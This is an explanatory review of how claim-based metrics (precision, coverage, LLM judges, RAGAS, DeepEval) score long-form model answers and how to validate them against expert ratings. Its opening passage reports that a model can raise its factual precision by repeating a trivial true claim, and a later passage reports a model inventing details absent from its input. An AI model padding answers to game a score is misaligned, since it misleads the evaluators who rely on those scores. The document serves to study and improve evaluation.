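Models can also raise precision by repeating themselves. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect factual precision. Repetition can also raise scores when answers are compared with a reference answer. Suppose answer A restated the bleeding risk three more times and the extractor counted each restatement as a separate claim. The answer's precision would rise from 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 to 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 and its F1 from 0.55 to 0.63, although the patient would learn nothing new.

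*Core* addresses this by counting only claims that are informative and different from one another. Evaluators can also test a metric for this kind of weakness by adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to every summary and measuring how much the scores change, a method described in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024).

### A test with a complete list of facts

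The Formula 1 study in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, by Juan Santillana, measures coverage against a complete list of facts instead of one expert's selection. A program derives the facts by applying fixed rules to public timing data on laps, pit stops and tyres. For an "undercut", an attempt to pass a rival by stopping for fresh tyres first, the facts are both drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

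The benchmark has 7,253 race decisions from 157 races, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Six general-purpose models explained a sample of 207 decisions, using race data supplied in the prompt. A language model split each explanation into claims, and a program checked the claims against the race data to calculate precision and coverage. The table gives the results for Portuguese, with F1 as the score that combines precision and coverage.

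| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |

The paper's headline result, that Grok 4.3 had the highest precision and the lowest F1, is fragile. Grok led GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001, and its F1 was the lowest only in Portuguese. Its F1 was the best in English, at 0.858, and the second best in Spanish.

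The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more reliable. It had the lowest precision and the highest F1 in both Spanish and Portuguese, by clear margins in Portuguese. The most precise model did not have the highest F1 in any of the three languages.

Santillana repeated the test with US weather forecasts, using 150 records per language and five of the six models. The facts were temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. Grok was the most precise in every language but never had the best F1. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.864) but the highest coverage (0.850, versus about 0.5 for the others). The effect was milder overall because a forecast has few facts to omit.

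Santillana tested in English whether coverage was low only because the models had not been asked for every fact. When a prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Coverage rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini and fell for the other three.

Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the average hardly changed (0.55 before, 0.52 after). The paper doesn't explain the drop. It does report that failed claim extractions at one point counted as zeros, which reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. The experiment shows that asking for completeness doesn't reliably improve coverage, but it is weak evidence that asking makes coverage worse.

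The study is also limited by having a single author and no human judges. Its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of a separate language model on 120 explanations. A content filter blocked about a third of the English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so the English comparison is less even than the others.

The fact list is also complete only for the types of fact the program looks for. One model said that a driver's teammate was Verstappen and credited him with a swing in the title fight, though neither detail was in its input data. The extractor had no category for such claims, so it never listed them and the explanation got a perfect precision score. Even with a complete list of reference facts, scoring therefore needs an extractor that can recognise unexpected claims.

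### True statements that the reference leaves out

Precision against a reference answer penalises any claim missing from the reference, whether the claim is true or invented. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to false alarms. Three small models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator checked the 900 answers for contradictions and false specific claims. The annotator found such errors in 401 answers. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.81).

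Seven LLM judges then graded the same answers with two main prompts. Under the first, anything the reference didn't support counted as a hallucination. Under the second, the judges were to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. The table gives totals across the three answering models for three of the judges.

| Judge | Good answers flagged, first prompt | Good answers flagged, second prompt | Bad answers missed, first prompt | Bad answers missed, second prompt |
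|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 of 499 | 76 of 499 | 4 of 401 | 47 of 401 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 of 499 | 54 of 499 | 43 of 401 | 58 of 401 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 of 499 | 26 of 499 | 108 of 401 | 260 of 401 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the good answers. The second prompt removed most of these false alarms, but GPT-5.4 then missed 43 more errors. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less because it had applied the first prompt more leniently. Llama 3 8B became so lenient with the second prompt that it missed most of the bad answers, so a better definition doesn't help every judge.

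Extra detail caused many of the false alarms. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it from the answers, the false-alarm rate with the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The reference answers in these datasets are short, so almost any full answer adds something. The problem should be smaller with a physician's 89-word reference answer, which leaves out less, but it won't disappear.

The usual fix is to label each of the model's claims as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses the labels "supported", "refuted" and "unverifiable" in its prompt for a biomedical judge. The judge must use only the evidence provided, and must choose "refuted" if the evidence contradicts one part of a claim and supports another. Reporting the share of claims with each label lets readers distinguish a model that contradicts the expert's answer from one that only adds to it.

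The three labels still don't separate dangerous unmentioned claims from harmless ones. In answer C, five claims are supported, none is contradicted and one, the fatal paracetamol dose, is not mentioned in the reference answer. It gets the same label as a harmless remark about prescriptions. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to check the unmentioned claims against another source, such as a drug database.

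### Claims that go slightly too far

Some claims fall between the three labels. If a physician writes that a patient "may consider" a drug and the model writes that the patient "should" take it, the reference mentions the point but doesn't fully support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives such cases their own labels. "Strength inflation" means the model states a point more strongly or with more certainty than the source does. "Scope inflation" means the model extends the point to more people, such as from a subgroup to everyone. If the source doesn't make the point, the claim is an "unsupported addition".

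*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) applies a more permissive standard to clinical notes, counting medically reasonable inferences as supported, even a diagnosis the physician never named. This avoids penalising a model for normal clinical reasoning, but a plausible wrong diagnosis could also pass as supported. Two evaluators may therefore mean quite different things by "supported".

These borderline claims are also hard to label consistently. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, models answered three-part questions from material that covered only some of the parts. Telling the models to use only the material stopped nearly all invention, but they still overstated what it contained. For example, one turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "No". In the final round of checks, the author and the LLM judge agreed on only 20 of 30 verdicts. When a stronger model replaced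 the judge, the share of covered parts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to add a claim rose from 2% to 17%, although the answers were the same.

### Two faithfulness scores that treat silence differently

RAGAS and DeepEval both report "faithfulness" to the supplied documents. They differ in how they score claims that the documents neither support nor contradict, and each can give misleading results.

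RAGAS counts these claims against the answer, so it marked down all twenty responses in the same pilot, including the five that the author had judged clean. If any score below 1 means that a response contains an unsupported claim, RAGAS agreed with the author on 15 of the 20, which is no better than flagging every response without reading it. No cut-off separated the clean responses from the flawed ones. The study's own judge, which had rules for correctly withholding an answer, agreed with the author on 19.

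Only the author labelled these responses. The pilot also tested RAGAS on a task it was not designed for, because a good response often had to say that the material didn't cover part of the question.

DeepEval can give a high faithfulness score to answers that have no documents to support them. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with several search methods and once with no documents. The answers written without documents scored highest, at 0.978, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 for the others. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval looks for claims that contradict the documents, and these answers had no documents to contradict.

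The problem showed up in a second score, answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question. It was 0.287 without documents and at least 0.658 with them. Neither number measures whether the answers were medically correct.

RAGAS in effect treats "not mentioned" as an error, while DeepEval treats it as acceptable. An evaluator who compares answers with a reference has to make the same choice when reducing the three labels to a single score.

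### One lethal error counts as much as one trivial omission

Coverage and precision are proportions of claims, so a single serious error has little effect on a long answer's score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many planets the solar system has. If an answer names all the planets but says there are nine, it scores almost as well as a correct answer, because the wrong number is one claim among many.

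The test covered 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, then produced one version without the most important fact and another with that fact wrong. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for questions with a single correct answer. FActScore measures factual precision. GPT-4o also decided which claims were vital.

| Score | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
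| FActScore, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Coverage, all claims | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Coverage, vital claims only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore unchanged. Counting only vital claims made the scores much more sensitive. A wrong key fact then lowered precision by 24 points instead of 6. But precision on vital claims still did not reflect the omission, because it covers only claims that are present. The coverage results probably overstate the effect of removing one fact, since the shortened answers contained about five fewer claims on average.

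Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. This caught 89.5% of the answers with a wrong key fact but also flagged 45.0% of the originals. A rule this strict needs an accurate matcher and a short list of vital claims.

Metrics for medical reports can penalize minor errors more than serious ones. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), every metric tested gave higher scores to reports with one clinically significant error than to reports with insignificant ones. The significant errors had changed fewer words. Counting claims should reduce this problem, because a wrong dose is one wrong claim however few words it takes. But the wrong dose would still count no more than a wrong appointment time.

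Must-have labels help with omissions, but they don't distinguish a dangerous addition from a harmless one. Wu and colleagues rate the potential harm of both omissions and additions. They asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case and condensed the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for taking it, and 4 to 6 indicate uncertainty. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and more serious errors weigh more in both precision and coverage.

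Listing bad actions in advance lets the score penalise a dangerous recommendation that an ordinary reference answer would not mention. The score still can't penalise a dangerous recommendation that nobody anticipated, because precision counts only recommendations that match the list. The method also needed 12,747 physician ratings for 100 cases, which few organisations could afford. As a cheaper compromise, the physician could add a few "must not say" claims to each reference answer, such as any paracetamol dose above 4 g a day.

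### True claims in a misleading order

Splitting an answer into claims discards their order. Suppose a physician tells a patient to take alendronate, a drug for osteoporosis, on getting up, then wait 30 minutes, then eat breakfast. A model gives the same three instructions but puts breakfast first. A patient who followed the model's order would absorb almost none of the drug. If the reference list has one claim per instruction, the model's answer may still get full marks for both coverage and precision.

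*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether scoring methods detect when true events are told in a misleading order. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to split 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events. They then shuffled each summary's events and had the model write a new summary in that order. Each event was still true, but the new order could suggest false causes. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, when the violence came first.

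The test measures how often a metric gives the true summary a higher score than the misleading one, where 50% is chance. FActScore, which used GPT-4o-mini to check single facts, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole summary at once.

Zheng and colleagues then designed DoveScore, which separates events from facts that don't depend on order. For the events, it multiplies the share that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

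DoveScore = event share × correct events × order score + (1 − event share) × correct other facts

"Event share" is the proportion of claims that are events. DoveScore reached 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only about one point better than having the same model read the whole summary. On the subtlest changes, it scored 57.9%, slightly below the best whole-text judge. The models are small by current standards and the benchmark consists of stories, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on medical advice.

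The practical solution for reference answers is to include the order of steps in the claim. For example, "Take alendronate at least 30 minutes before breakfast" is one claim, and the model's reversed instructions contradict it.

### Which measure catches which error

The table assumes accurate claim lists, correct matching and equal weights.

| Problem in the answer | Coverage | Precision against the reference | Contradiction rate | What else helps |
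|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim on a point the reference doesn't mention | Misses it | Falls, as for any addition | Misses it | Checking the claim against another source |
| Claim that contradicts the reference | Falls only if the reference claim loses its credit | Falls | Catches it | Extra weight for dangerous errors |
| Missing reference claim | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Must-have labels |
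| True extra detail (not an error) | No change | Falls unfairly | No change | A "not mentioned" label |
| Repetition of matching claims | No change | Rises | No change | Removing duplicates |
| Long list of possibilities | Often rises | Usually falls | Usually no change | Reporting the number of claims |
| Overstated certainty or scope | Usually misses it | Falls if matching is strict | Usually misses it | Separate labels for overstatement |
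| Refusal to answer | Zero | Undefined | Zero, the best score | Reporting the refusal rate |
| One lethal error in a long answer | Little or no change | Falls slightly | Rises slightly at most | Severity weights and "must not say" claims |
| True claims in a misleading order | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reference claims that state the order |

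## How to test a metric against experts

A coverage score is useful only if experts also prefer the answers and models that score higher. To test this, an evaluator collects answers, has experts judge them without seeing the metric's scores, and measures how closely the scores match the experts' judgements. The result depends on who the experts are, what the evaluator asks them, which systems wrote the answers and how the evaluator groups the scores.

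### What to ask, and whom

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the human judgements that a metric is usually compared with: quality ratings, rankings of systems, preferences between two answers, and labels. Experts can supply all four by doing three kinds of task.

Experts can rate each answer, for example from 1 to 5. Their ratings test whether coverage matches what they value, including points missing from the reference list. The question should match the metric, so experts should rate completeness when the metric is coverage. A rating of overall quality also reflects false claims, which coverage can't detect.

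Experts can also choose the better of two answers to the same question, as in Ru and colleagues' test of RAGChecker. Differences in question difficulty then can't affect the comparison. But a preference doesn't show whether the better answer was good enough to give to a patient.

The third task is to decide whether an answer supports each claim in the reference. This checks the matcher directly and shows which claims it gets wrong, but it doesn't check whether the reference claims were the right ones to look for. A matcher could agree with experts on every verdict and still produce higher coverage scores for answers that the same experts thought were worse. A thorough test therefore needs claim verdicts and either ratings or preferences.

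The same metric can look good or useless depending on whose ratings it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. An LLM judge's scores correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in ratings.

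Raters can therefore agree without measuring what the evaluator wants to know. Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because the experts saw each other's scores and then rated a second time, while the crowdworkers rated only once.

### Which statistic to use

Five statistics are common:

- Pearson's correlation measures how close the metric's scores and the experts' ratings come to a straight-line relationship, from −1 to 1.
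- Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks, so it measures whether the metric puts the answers in the experts' order.
- Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.
- Cohen's kappa is for labels, such as "supported" and "not supported", and measures how far two raters agree beyond chance.
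- Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters, missing judgements and ordered scales.

Pearson's correlation suits continuous scores such as coverage, but a single extreme value can distort it. Kendall's tau avoids that problem by ignoring the size of differences, but this means a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. Ties also cause problems for rank statistics. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if experts rate 100 answers from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score.

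Percent agreement can be misleading for claim verdicts. If experts consider 90 of 100 claims supported, a matcher that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero. The rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are more useful. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

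A correlation can't show whether a metric is too harsh, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models graded 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Compared with human graders, the most lenient model was 30 points too generous and the harshest was 189 points too severe. Errors like these matter when the model being tested has to reach a fixed standard, such as 80% coverage.

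Correlations also depend on how much the answers vary in quality. Almost any metric can separate excellent answers from nonsense, so the test should use answers that differ in quality about as much as those the metric will later need to tell apart.

### Answer-level and system-level agreement

Answer-level agreement is how closely a metric follows experts across single answers. System-level agreement is how closely its ranking of whole systems, by average score, follows theirs. A metric can do very well on one and fail on the other. In this invented example, two systems answer the same four questions:

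| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Experts' rating of Y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Metric's score for X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Metric's score for Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The metric's correlation with the experts is 1.0 within each system and 0.91 across all eight answers. But the experts prefer X to Y on every question, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two systems. It tracks how hard the questions are, and both systems do worse on the harder ones.

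*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways of grouping scores before calculating a correlation. The table applies them to the example and adds the decision each one helps with.

| Grouping | Result in the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Across one system's answers, then averaged over systems | 1.0 | Finding a system's weakest answers |
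| All answers pooled | 0.91 | None clearly, because it mixes questions and systems |
| Across systems on one question, then averaged over questions | Undefined, because the metric always ties | Choosing the best of several answers to a question |
| Across the systems' average scores | Undefined, because the averages tie | Choosing a system |

The metric would not help a hospital choose between systems X and Y, but a hospital that has already chosen X could still use it to decide which answers a physician should check first, because it puts X's answers in exactly the right order.

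A metric with large random errors on single answers can still rank systems well, because the errors average out. If its random error has a standard deviation of 0.30 per answer, the error in an average over 200 questions has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. It could be good enough for comparing models but far too unreliable for deciding whether a single answer to a patient is safe.

### How many systems and answers

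System-level agreement is hard to establish with only a few systems. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the experts' ranking exactly. With three systems, the chance is 1 in 6. Adding questions makes each system's average score more precise, but it doesn't make a chance match less likely.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric and the experts prefer the same member, so it gives partial credit for a ranking that is nearly right. Four systems form six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring systems gives an accuracy of 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics* (2024) describes a competition for translation metrics that used pairwise accuracy for both systems and single translations.

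The number of answers determines how precise the answer-level correlation is. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for a measured correlation of 0.70.

| Answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

These intervals assume that the answers are independent. When several systems answer the same questions, the evaluator should therefore resample whole questions, as for an average score. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) developed resampling methods for these correlations because researchers who tested summary metrics had no standard way to report uncertainty.

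They also developed permutation tests for comparing two metrics. The test swaps the two metrics' scores on randomly chosen answers, recalculates the difference between their correlations with the experts' judgements, and repeats this many times. If the swapped data rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Recommended sample sizes vary with the purpose. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, recommends at least 100 items. With three annotations per item, models that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100. Datasets on which people disagreed more needed more items for a precise result. Ranking several systems can take more items. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, a stable ranking took about 500 sentences for three systems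 and 1,000 for five or seven. Those figures come from listeners' preferences and may not apply to medical answers.

The sample also needs enough bad answers. For each metric in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a study of AI systems that form scientific claims, two annotators with PhD-level training rated 120 claims. The sample was balanced across five systems and deliberately included claims from across the range of automatic scores. The automatic scores had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.69 with the annotators' average ratings on two criteria, compared with 0.86 and 0.81 between the annotators. The paper concludes that the scores are a reasonable proxy for comparing systems, but correlations across single claims don't show whether the scores would rank the five systems correctly.

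If physicians have time to judge 400 answers, judging four systems on 100 questions each is more informative than judging one system on 400, unless the evaluator only wants to find that one system's weak answers.

### Brabant's test on one system

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a test on one system. Brabant works at Orange, a telecommunications company that was building a system to answer questions in French from 479 business documents. Employees wrote 96 questions, such as whether a customer who cancels because of a price increase has to pay fees. They wrote the reference answers too, and marked the passages that contained the information. Fifteen questions had no answer in the documents, so the correct response was to say so.

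The system retrieved five passages for each question and GPT-3.5 wrote the answer. Two employees then rated each answer from 1 to 5. They gave 1 to off-topic answers, 2 to factually wrong ones, and 5 only to factual, relevant answers with the right amount of detail. The raters were specialists in language models, not in the documents' subject. Their ratings correlated at 0.85. Brabant compared the average of their ratings with metrics from four software libraries: RAGAS, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

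RAGChecker's metrics correlated very strongly with the ratings, especially recall, which measures how much of the reference answer a response covers. METEOR, an older metric based on matching words, also did surprisingly well. Metrics called "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated weakly, as Brabant expected, because they don't use the reference answer. The confidence intervals were wide because there were only 96 questions.

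RAGChecker's "claim recall", the share of reference claims found in the retrieved passages, correlated suspiciously well with the ratings of the answers, at nearly 0.7, even though it is calculated without using the answers. A more direct measure of retrieval, the share of words in the marked passages that the system retrieved, correlated with the ratings at only 0.35. Brabant doubts that the higher figure arises only because good retrieval helps a system answer well, and suggests that claim recall also reflects how easy the question is or how easily the answer can be extracted from the passages.

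Brabant imagines a metric that measures only how difficult the question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human ratings. It would also give every system the same score, like the metric in the example with X and Y. A test on one system can't distinguish such a metric from a useful one.

The same doubt applies to RAGChecker's recall, since the study can't show how much of recall's strong correlation comes from question difficulty. The rating scale also refers to the reference answer, so the raters and the metric were partly comparing the answers with the same text. Experts who judged without a reference might have agreed less with the metric. Brabant argues that the method can still rule out metrics, because a metric that correlates poorly with the ratings isn't measuring what the raters judged.

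### Comparing answers to the same question

Brabant's main remedy is to include at least two systems, chosen to represent those the metric will later compare. The evaluator can then calculate the correlation across systems within each question and average the results, or correlate the systems' average scores. Asking experts which of two answers to the same question is better also removes the effect of question difficulty. Each added system gives the experts more work, and Brabant leaves open how to choose the best number of systems and questions.

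Translation researchers have measured how much differences in sentence difficulty can distort a pooled correlation. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella et al., 2024) introduced "sentinel metrics", which deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) tested one that sees only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled correlation with expert scores was 0.262, ranking it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU and BERTScore. When translations were compared only with others of the same sentence, it scored zero and tied for last place.

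Averaging correlations within questions works poorly when there are few systems, because with only two, each correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined. DiIanni and Deutsch instead take the difference in score between every two translations of the same sentence, then calculate one correlation over all the differences. The source-only metric again gets zero. The metric in the example with X and Y would also get zero, because the experts' differences are all one point and the metric's are all zero. This method uses the size of each difference and works with few systems, but one extreme score can distort the result.

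Gao and colleagues seem to disagree, because pooled Pearson correlation performed best when they compared 12 ways to measure agreement. They tested the methods using 32 metrics and 30 sets of human scores, and mainly judged how clearly each method separated one metric from another and how consistently it ranked the metrics when the researchers split the data in half. Both criteria reward stable results, but a metric that tracks difficulty can also get stable results, so neither criterion shows that the best-ranked metric follows quality. Comparing scores within each question and comparing system averages both remove the effect of difficulty, and the first did better on both criteria.

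A metric can also agree with experts for other wrong reasons, such as favouring longer answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple models using only the surface form of the texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An evaluator can check for an effect of length by calculating how well answer length alone predicts the experts' ratings. If it predicts them almost as well as coverage does, the test is weak evidence for coverage.

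### How far medical experts agree

Experts also disagree with each other, so a metric's results need to be interpreted with that disagreement in mind. The agreement between two experts who grade the same answers is often called the human ceiling.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations to test whether retrieved documents improve medical answers. Half of the 200 questions came from K-QA's patients and half from a set of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers.

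The experts checked each answer against a list of must-have statements, 1,924 in all. K-QA's physicians had labelled the statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o had extracted those for the exam questions from expert explanations. A medical student labelled 293 of the extracted statements and agreed with GPT-4o on which were must-have in 80.9% of cases (kappa 0.55), so the choice of statements was uncertain.

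One expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict expert lowered the scores of all four. The expert saw the answers in random order and did not know which model wrote them or whether it had used retrieval. Retrieval reduced completeness by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama.

To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues had a second expert repeat a random sample of each type of judgement. Medical students made the first two types in the table, and residents and clinical fellows made the other two.

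| Judgement | Items judged twice | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Did a cited reference come from this retrieved passage? | 416 | 0.926 (0.906 to 0.944) |
| Does this passage support a must-have statement? | 1,280 | 0.757 (0.638 to 0.852) |
| Does the answer support a must-have statement (completeness)? | 328 | 0.742 (0.666 to 0.812) |
| Is this statement in the answer factual? | 972 | 0.512 (0.372 to 0.636) |

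Experts agreed much more about completeness than about factuality. They judge completeness by comparing an answer with a fixed statement, but judging factuality also requires their own medical knowledge, and in this study they had to mark implausible or unverifiable statements as non-factual. Agreement on completeness was close to the kappa of 0.70 among the physicians who checked K-QA's claim verdicts, which suggests that experts can make the judgements behind a coverage score fairly consistently.

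The gap between 0.742 and 0.512 may overstate the difference, though. Kim and colleagues combined "fully supported" and "partially supported" before calculating agreement on completeness, which removed the disagreements between those two labels. Most statements in the answers were factual, and when one label is this common, a few disagreements can lower alpha considerably because chance agreement is high.

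Several panels that gave broader judgements agreed less. In the same study, two dermatology residents assessed lists of possible diagnoses for 40 patients and agreed with kappas of 0.50 and 0.45 on two criteria. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate 90 answers to patients' questions from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The panel's average rating had a reliability of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. A standard formula for the effect of panel size implies a reliability of about 0.16 for a single physician.

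In Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, ten psychiatrists rated two chatbots' answers about the antidepressant escitalopram. Their agreement was only 0.110 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. They used a three-point scale and considered most answers accurate and safe, so there were few differences between answers for them to agree on. These studies used different statistics and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat one clinician's overall rating as the truth.

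Having only two experts per answer makes disagreement hard to study. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of the cases in that benchmark had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. The analysis left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Some of it could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this couldn't be measured because none of them graded the same case twice. Using three experts per answer and asking each to regrade a few answers would address both problems.

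### What a low ceiling does to a metric's results

Disagreement among experts lowers the highest correlation that any metric can reach. Part of each rating is random error, which even a perfect metric can't predict. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the limit. If two similar panels rate the same answers and their average ratings correlate at *r*, then:

highest possible correlation with one panel = √*r*

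If the panels correlate at 0.50, a perfect metric would correlate with either one at 0.71. This is higher than the correlation between the panels because a perfect metric adds no random error of its own. A metric can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being better than an expert.

In Brabant's study, two raters' scores correlated at 0.85, which Brabant treated as the highest correlation a metric could be expected to reach. By Cumlin's formula, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.92 with one rater and at about 0.96 with the average of the two, which Brabant used. The second figure is higher because averaging cancels some of the raters' error.

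The limit helps show whether a low correlation comes from the metric or from unreliable ratings. Cumlin examined a speech-quality metric that correlated with listeners at 0.87 overall but at only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The limit for those recordings was 0.70, so unreliable ratings explained only part of the drop. To estimate the limit, Cumlin recommends using at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the experts rely on the same outdated guideline, they will agree closely and the limit will look high, but a metric that uses current information will seem wrong.

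Low agreement among human judges can also make a metric look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used a public dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it, or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the same pairs. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the people, and between their majority label and the model's.

| Sentence pairs | Share of dataset | Among people | Majority and model |
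|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, but this advantage comes from the pairs on which people disagreed. When all five people gave the same label, the model chose a different one 11% of the time. Those errors are real, although people's perfect score in that row is guaranteed because the row includes only unanimous pairs.

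Random guessing can benefit in the same way. Suppose two experts disagree about whether an answer supports a claim. Any yes-or-no verdict will match one of them, so a coin toss agrees with the experts half the time on such claims, although they never agree with each other. The more such claims a test contains, the easier it is for a metric to match or beat the human ceiling.

Evaluators can report results separately for claims on which all the experts agreed. If a matcher disagrees with the experts on one of those claims, it is probably wrong. When the experts disagree with each other, some of them may accept the matcher's verdict, and it may be better to rewrite the reference claim.

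## Agreement with clinicians

Clinicians usually agree with a language model about whether a text supports a single claim. In three studies of LLM-written answers and summaries, the model's verdict matched the clinicians' in 83% to 93% of cases. There is much less evidence on whether the resulting scores identify the best answers or the best models. In one study, physicians ranked eight models in almost the same order as a claim-based score did. Published correlations for single answers are lower, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, but none of them is for a score that measures reference coverage.

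### Matching claims that physicians wrote

Chen and colleagues built MedFaith-Eval to evaluate MedAgent-R1. The benchmark has 800 questions, 200 from each of four existing medical benchmarks, with up to 60 documents per question collected through a search. Three board-certified physicians, working independently at first, wrote the claims that a good summary of those documents should contain. A claim entered the final list if at least two of them endorsed it. Agreement between the physicians, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72.

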